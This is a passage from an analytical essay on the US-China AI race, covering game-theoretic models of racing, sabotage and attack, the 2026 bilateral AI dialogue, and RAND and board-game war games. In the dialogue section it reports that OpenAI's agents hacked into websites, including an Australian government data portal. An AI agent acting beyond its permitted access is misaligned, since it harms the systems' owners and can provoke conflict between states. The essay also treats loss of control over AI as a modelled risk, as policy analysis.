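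Some measures could backfire by removing this doubt. If the Pentagon suddenly announced strict rules for weapons designed by superhuman AI, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon would soon have such weapons. Suppose the rival again gives each of the two claims a 50% chance and thinks the leader is 75% likely to want domination. It estimates the risk at about 19%, so it waits. If the new rules lowered the last figure to 60% but raised the other two to 60%, the risk would be about 22%, and the rival would attack. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this danger, because new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. This seems right for routine rules adopted early, but less so for dramatic rules adopted during a crisis.

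### Depending less on the leader's promises

A weaker side that could survive the leader's worst behaviour would need less reassurance. Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, builds on this idea. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would protect its computer networks, infrastructure and population against AI-enabled attacks and practise working through disruption.

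The promises are the weakest part, and Mazarr admits that the two governments do not trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. He expects the other parts to make the promises easier to keep. He wants each side to have many ways to retaliate, as in the Cold War, so that neither could expect to attack without being punished.

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States protect itself without waiting for China to agree. Their strategy is to survive the transition to artificial general intelligence, whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Another country could do the same without having to trust anyone.

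The game shows why protection could help. It assumes that an attack always prevents domination. If the attack works only with probability s, and war costs the same either way, the rival attacks if

p > c / (sL).

| | Chance of domination above which the rival attacks |
|---|---|
| Original game | 20% |
| The leader disperses its data centres, so an attack works half the time | 40% |
| The rival's own defences also halve its loss from domination | 80% |

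A well-defended rival would also be a less attractive target. If its defences cut an aggressive leader's gain from 60 to 30, a penalty of 30 would be enough to make the leader keep its promise.

However, these defences have to keep working as the leader's AI improves. A country that falls years behind may not be able to protect its networks against systems it has never seen. Mazarr avoids this problem by assuming that progress will be gradual and uneven. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master quickly, and that new discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. If progress is much faster than he assumes, these defences could fail when the weaker side most needs them.

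The leader could also make peace more valuable to the rival. Patell and Guest suggest emphasising uses of AI that would help everyone, such as eradicating diseases. In their game, peace gives the rival nothing beyond what it already has. If peace gave it an extra 30, which it would lose by attacking or being dominated, the threshold would rise from 20% to about 38%. But a promise of future benefits is as easy to break as a promise of restraint. The rival would have more reason to believe in benefits that had already begun to arrive, such as medicines its hospitals were using.

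Preserving a balance of capabilities would do the most to make waiting safer, because the rival would not have to judge the leader's intentions. Patell and Guest cite a proposal by James Petrie and Onni Aarne to build limits into AI chips, so that a country with the means to pull ahead could prove it was holding back. The two sides could then stay roughly level even if one had much better laboratories. The technology may take several years to develop, and inspectors would still have to look for chips without it.

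A balance requires the most from the leader, which would have to give up an advantage it might otherwise use to defend itself or grow richer. It would also need to know that its rival was not secretly using the pause to overtake it. Since 2022 the United States has instead restricted China's access to chips to stay ahead.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China held their first official talks under a new AI dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, in September 2026. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit later that week to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

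The channel could prevent a war that starts because one government mistakes a hack by the other country's AI agents for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not deliberate. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes LaRoche and an investor, Stephen Wu, who says the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who sits at each end. The two governments had not publicly settled either question when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

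The two presidents reached an understanding about military AI at that meeting. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi said publicly that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement Bessent described (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

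Keeping people in charge could make an accidental war less likely, but it does not reassure a rival that fears what those people would choose to do. Both presidents made promises that, in the terms of Patell and Guest's game, they would lose little by breaking. Regular meetings still have some value because they let each government notice changes in the other's intentions and could lead to stronger commitments later.

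Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident in that lead, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

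The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a more demanding agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to define what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and agree on consequences for failing to report one. Such a penalty would be small, but it would be the first in the dialogue.

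## What do models and exercises built for the AI race predict?

Models built for the AI race mostly predict that states will race even when both sides would be better off holding back. They are less useful for predicting what the weaker side will do once it has fallen behind, because most of them let a state only race or hold back. War games built for the AI race also let players attack, threaten or surrender, but the players are few, mostly American or British, and have nothing real to lose.

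### Why two states race when both would rather not

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equally capable countries, one of which is certain to build AGI. Each chooses whether to proceed carefully or to go faster and pay less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If either country hurries, both also lose an amount c, which represents dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI that escapes control, or a war between great powers.

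Let x be the chance that a careful country beats one that hurries, which is less than a half. Hurrying is the best choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by hurrying while its rival stays careful. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both hurry although both would do better if neither did. If it is smaller, neither country has a reason to change course on its own, whether both are careful or both are already hurrying.

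The result depends heavily on what the loser keeps. Suppose A is 10, c is 2 and x is 20%:

| | Loser gets 1 | Loser gets 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5.5 each | 7.5 each |
| Only one hurries | 6.2 for that country, 0.8 for the other | 7 for that country, 4 for the other |
| Both hurry | 3.5 each | 5.5 each |

If the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 1, a country does better by hurrying, whether its rival is careful (6.2 instead of 5.5) or also hurries (3.5 instead of 0.8). Both therefore hurry, and each ends up with 3.5. If the loser gets 5, a country facing a careful rival gets 7 by hurrying and 7.5 by being careful, so both can stay careful. This becomes possible once the loser's payoff exceeds about 3.3, a third of the winner's.

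A larger share for the loser makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. A country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too, even in the right-hand column. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to find ways to verify each other's restraint.

They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round there is a chance p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Let g be how much more a careful country earns per round than one that hurries alone. If each country sticks to one policy until AGI arrives, both can stay careful if

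((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < g.

In the left-hand column of the table, the second bracket is 0.7. Careful development has to earn only about 0.08 more per round than hurrying if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but 0.7 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer. Careful development also may not earn more at all, since a company that releases a better model sooner usually attracts more customers.

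### Whether fear of catastrophe slows the race

In the RAND model, a large enough danger gives both countries a reason to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, instead finds that the size of a possible disaster has no effect on when two players already in a race deploy AGI. In Tan's model, a disaster would harm both players equally, whoever caused it, and the second to deploy gets almost nothing.

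A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose any deployment has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each state D, and otherwise gives the first state to deploy a prize worth 10. A state that waits expects its rival to deploy instead. The two choices are then worth

8 − 0.2D for deploying, and

−0.2D for waiting.

Deploying is better than waiting by 8, whether D is 100 or a million. If D is 100, deploying is worth −12 on average, but the state still deploys because waiting is worth −20. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the *suicide region*. The region grows with D, because a worse disaster makes deploying worth less than zero on average in more cases without making anyone wait. Tan also expects smaller accidents to be useless as warnings, since the winner would still take everything.

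This result depends on the assumption that waiting makes nobody safer. Suppose instead that if one state waits, the other has an even chance of waiting too. Waiting is then worth −0.1D, so a state waits if D is more than 80. A government that thinks its rival might follow its example therefore has reason to care how bad the disaster would be.

Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AGI pay for the damage, or making the winner share the prize. If the winner in the example had to give up half, it would gain nothing extra by going first. But a state with a decisive advantage could refuse to do either, so its rival would have to trust the kind of promise that Patell and Guest found hard to make credible.

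*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, is more hopeful. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), it treats the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In this view, a race would make great-power war and loss of control so much more likely that a rational state should prefer mutual restraint even to winning. This resembles the right-hand column of the table above, except that states hold back because racing is dangerous, not because of the loser's share.

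Roussel and colleagues built a model that can produce either kind of race. Two states, one of which may be ahead, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. A state that pauses can still win but is less likely to. The chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve as Hirshleifer's difference form. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose C.

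Their formulas give the value of C above which a state prefers to pause. The figures below assume that the loser keeps nothing and that luck plays a fairly small part. In the uneven match, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state in an even match | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The leader in an uneven match | Always pauses | 1.4 |
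| The weaker side in an uneven match | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose both governments think that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good, so C is 3. If they are evenly matched, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If they are unevenly matched, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The weaker side then races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome *subversion*.

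A leader that slows down out of caution may therefore tempt its rival to gamble. But if the loser kept 30% of the prize, the weaker side's threshold would fall from 3.6 to 2.2, and that side would pause too.

Roussel and colleagues think states are moving closer to wanting a moratorium because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the government safety summits that began in 2023. These are good evidence of public concern, but a government can share that concern and still fear losing to a rival more.

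### What changes when states can sabotage or attack

In the models above, neither state can interfere with the other's project. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China can sabotage each other. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both do it and neither gains from the exchange. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough.

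Root then adds repeated play, the option to strike first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because game theorists usually expect it to help. Abraham and colleagues, for example, find that two countries can stay careful for a long time if each threatens to hurry forever once the other cheats. But a wonder weapon could make a cheating state too strong to punish.

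Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. The two governments might then work together to keep it from spreading.

| Model | Each state's choices | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Develop AGI carefully or hurry | Both hurry if the prize outweighs the shared danger | How much less the loser gets than the winner |
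| Tan | Deploy AGI or wait | Both race, however great the danger | Waiting brings neither safety nor a share of the prize |
| Katzke and Futerman | Race or hold back | Both hold back if they trust each other | A race is too dangerous even for the winner |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Racing, pausing, or a race by the weaker side alone | How much worse losing control is than losing the race |
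| Root | Cooperate or sabotage, with strikes added later | Mutual sabotage | Sabotage pays whatever the rival does |

The RAND model can be extended to cover all three responses that a weaker side might choose. Abraham and colleagues assume that the loser always gains something from the winner's AI. They also include war in the shared cost c, as if it were an accident that nobody chose. Suppose instead that B can be negative, because the winner might use its AI against the loser, and that one country has fallen so far behind that it has only a 10% chance of winning. A and c are still 10 and 2. The weaker country now has three options:

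- It can keep racing while the leader hurries, which is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9B − 2, or 0.9B − 1.
- It can give up. The leader is then sure to win and has no reason to hurry, so the shared danger disappears and the weaker country gets B.
- It can attack, which ends the race but costs it 5.

| What the loser gets, B | Keep racing | Give up | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 1 | −5 |
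| −10 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

In this example, the weaker country submits if B is above −5 and attacks if it is below, so a country that expects to gain nothing from its rival's victory still submits. It attacks only if it expects to end up much worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Even with B at −10, it won't attack unless it thinks the attack is more than 50% likely to succeed, because if the attack failed it would suffer the losses of both war and defeat.

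These numbers are invented, and the order of the choices depends on them. The weaker country might keep racing instead of giving up if a failed race were less dangerous or its chances were better. But the example shows how much a model's prediction can depend on the moves it allows. Without the attack column, a country facing −10 would have no reason to prefer one choice to another. If the model left out the option of giving up, every weaker state would look determined to resist.

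### What players have done in AI war games

In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. The players first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold for AGI and asked the government for direct support.

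Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require skipping the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

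The players had all read the same scenario, so their disagreement supports the idea that beliefs about a lead can matter as much as the lead itself. The disagreement also matches the formal models, in which a government's incentive to race grows with the gap it sees between winning and losing. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. The players also had to decide how much to believe the Chinese timetable and the American company's claims.

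An AI crisis may not have an obvious enemy. In four runs of another RAND scenario, the players' most pressing need was to find out who was responsible for what was happening (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025). A weaker side might attack the leader without good reason if it blamed the leader for an accident or for the actions of an AI system that nobody controlled.

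Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, typically has four teams, which play countries such as the United States and China and developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said attempts to make it much shorter had not worked. He and his colleagues find in-person games more instructive than the online version.

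The facilitators drew lessons from 43 games, played for almost 200 hours in total over four years. They found that teams spied on each other, used cyberattacks widely and had great difficulty cooperating. Games more typically ended with several winners than with one team taking everything. If that happened in reality, there might be no decisive lead to fight over. But these findings are the facilitators' reflections on the games, which are less reliable than a count of every decision the teams made.

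The sabotage in these games resembles Root's equilibrium, as does the sabotage in the exercises that David Abecassis watched.

Players have also found reasons for the weaker side to give way. In one game that started about nine months before superintelligence, China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and willing to risk losing control of its AI. By one account, China would have accepted almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, and could not win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. Another person familiar with the game thought China could have played more aggressively. The late start may explain much of this outcome, because it left China little time to catch up, find allies or prepare an attack.

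### How much the games can prove

War games are better at exposing options and disagreements than at predicting what governments will do. Girven, who worked on Infinite Potential, presents the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative. They can show officials what information they would need in a crisis and which assumptions divide them, but not how often a real government would go to war.

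The small number of games is part of the problem. If no team in six independent games chose to attack, the true chance of an attack in such a game could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. After 43 games without an attack, it could still be about 7%. Applying these limits to real crises also assumes that players behave like real leaders. Players face no real consequences for ordering a missile strike, so they may be more reckless than they would be in office. They may also be more cautious, since their country isn't really about to lose its independence.

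The designers usually decide in advance who leads and by how much. In Two Moonshots, they set China's timetable, though the players could doubt it. Cyber Surprise, another Infinite Potential scenario, puts China ahead. Such a scenario can show how Americans might behave as the weaker side, but setting the lead in advance removes much of the uncertainty about it that Goldstein and Kreps consider so dangerous.

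The choice of players is harder to correct. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants, a fairly large sample that included senior officials, analysts and technical experts. But the scenario was a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, so the results provide little evidence about how states respond to a rival's lead. CNAS's proposed exercise on stopping China from developing AGI would also focus on American decisions.

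A few organisers have run exercises outside the United States and Britain. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) describes sessions that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members. Such officials would help decide whether middle powers joined an AI leader or allied against it, but the sessions dealt with a different kind of crisis.

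Chinese decisions are the hardest to simulate. In a July 2026 exercise described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two US House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. It may have learned how China usually behaves in cyberspace, but no rival had a decisive AI lead when China carried out those operations.
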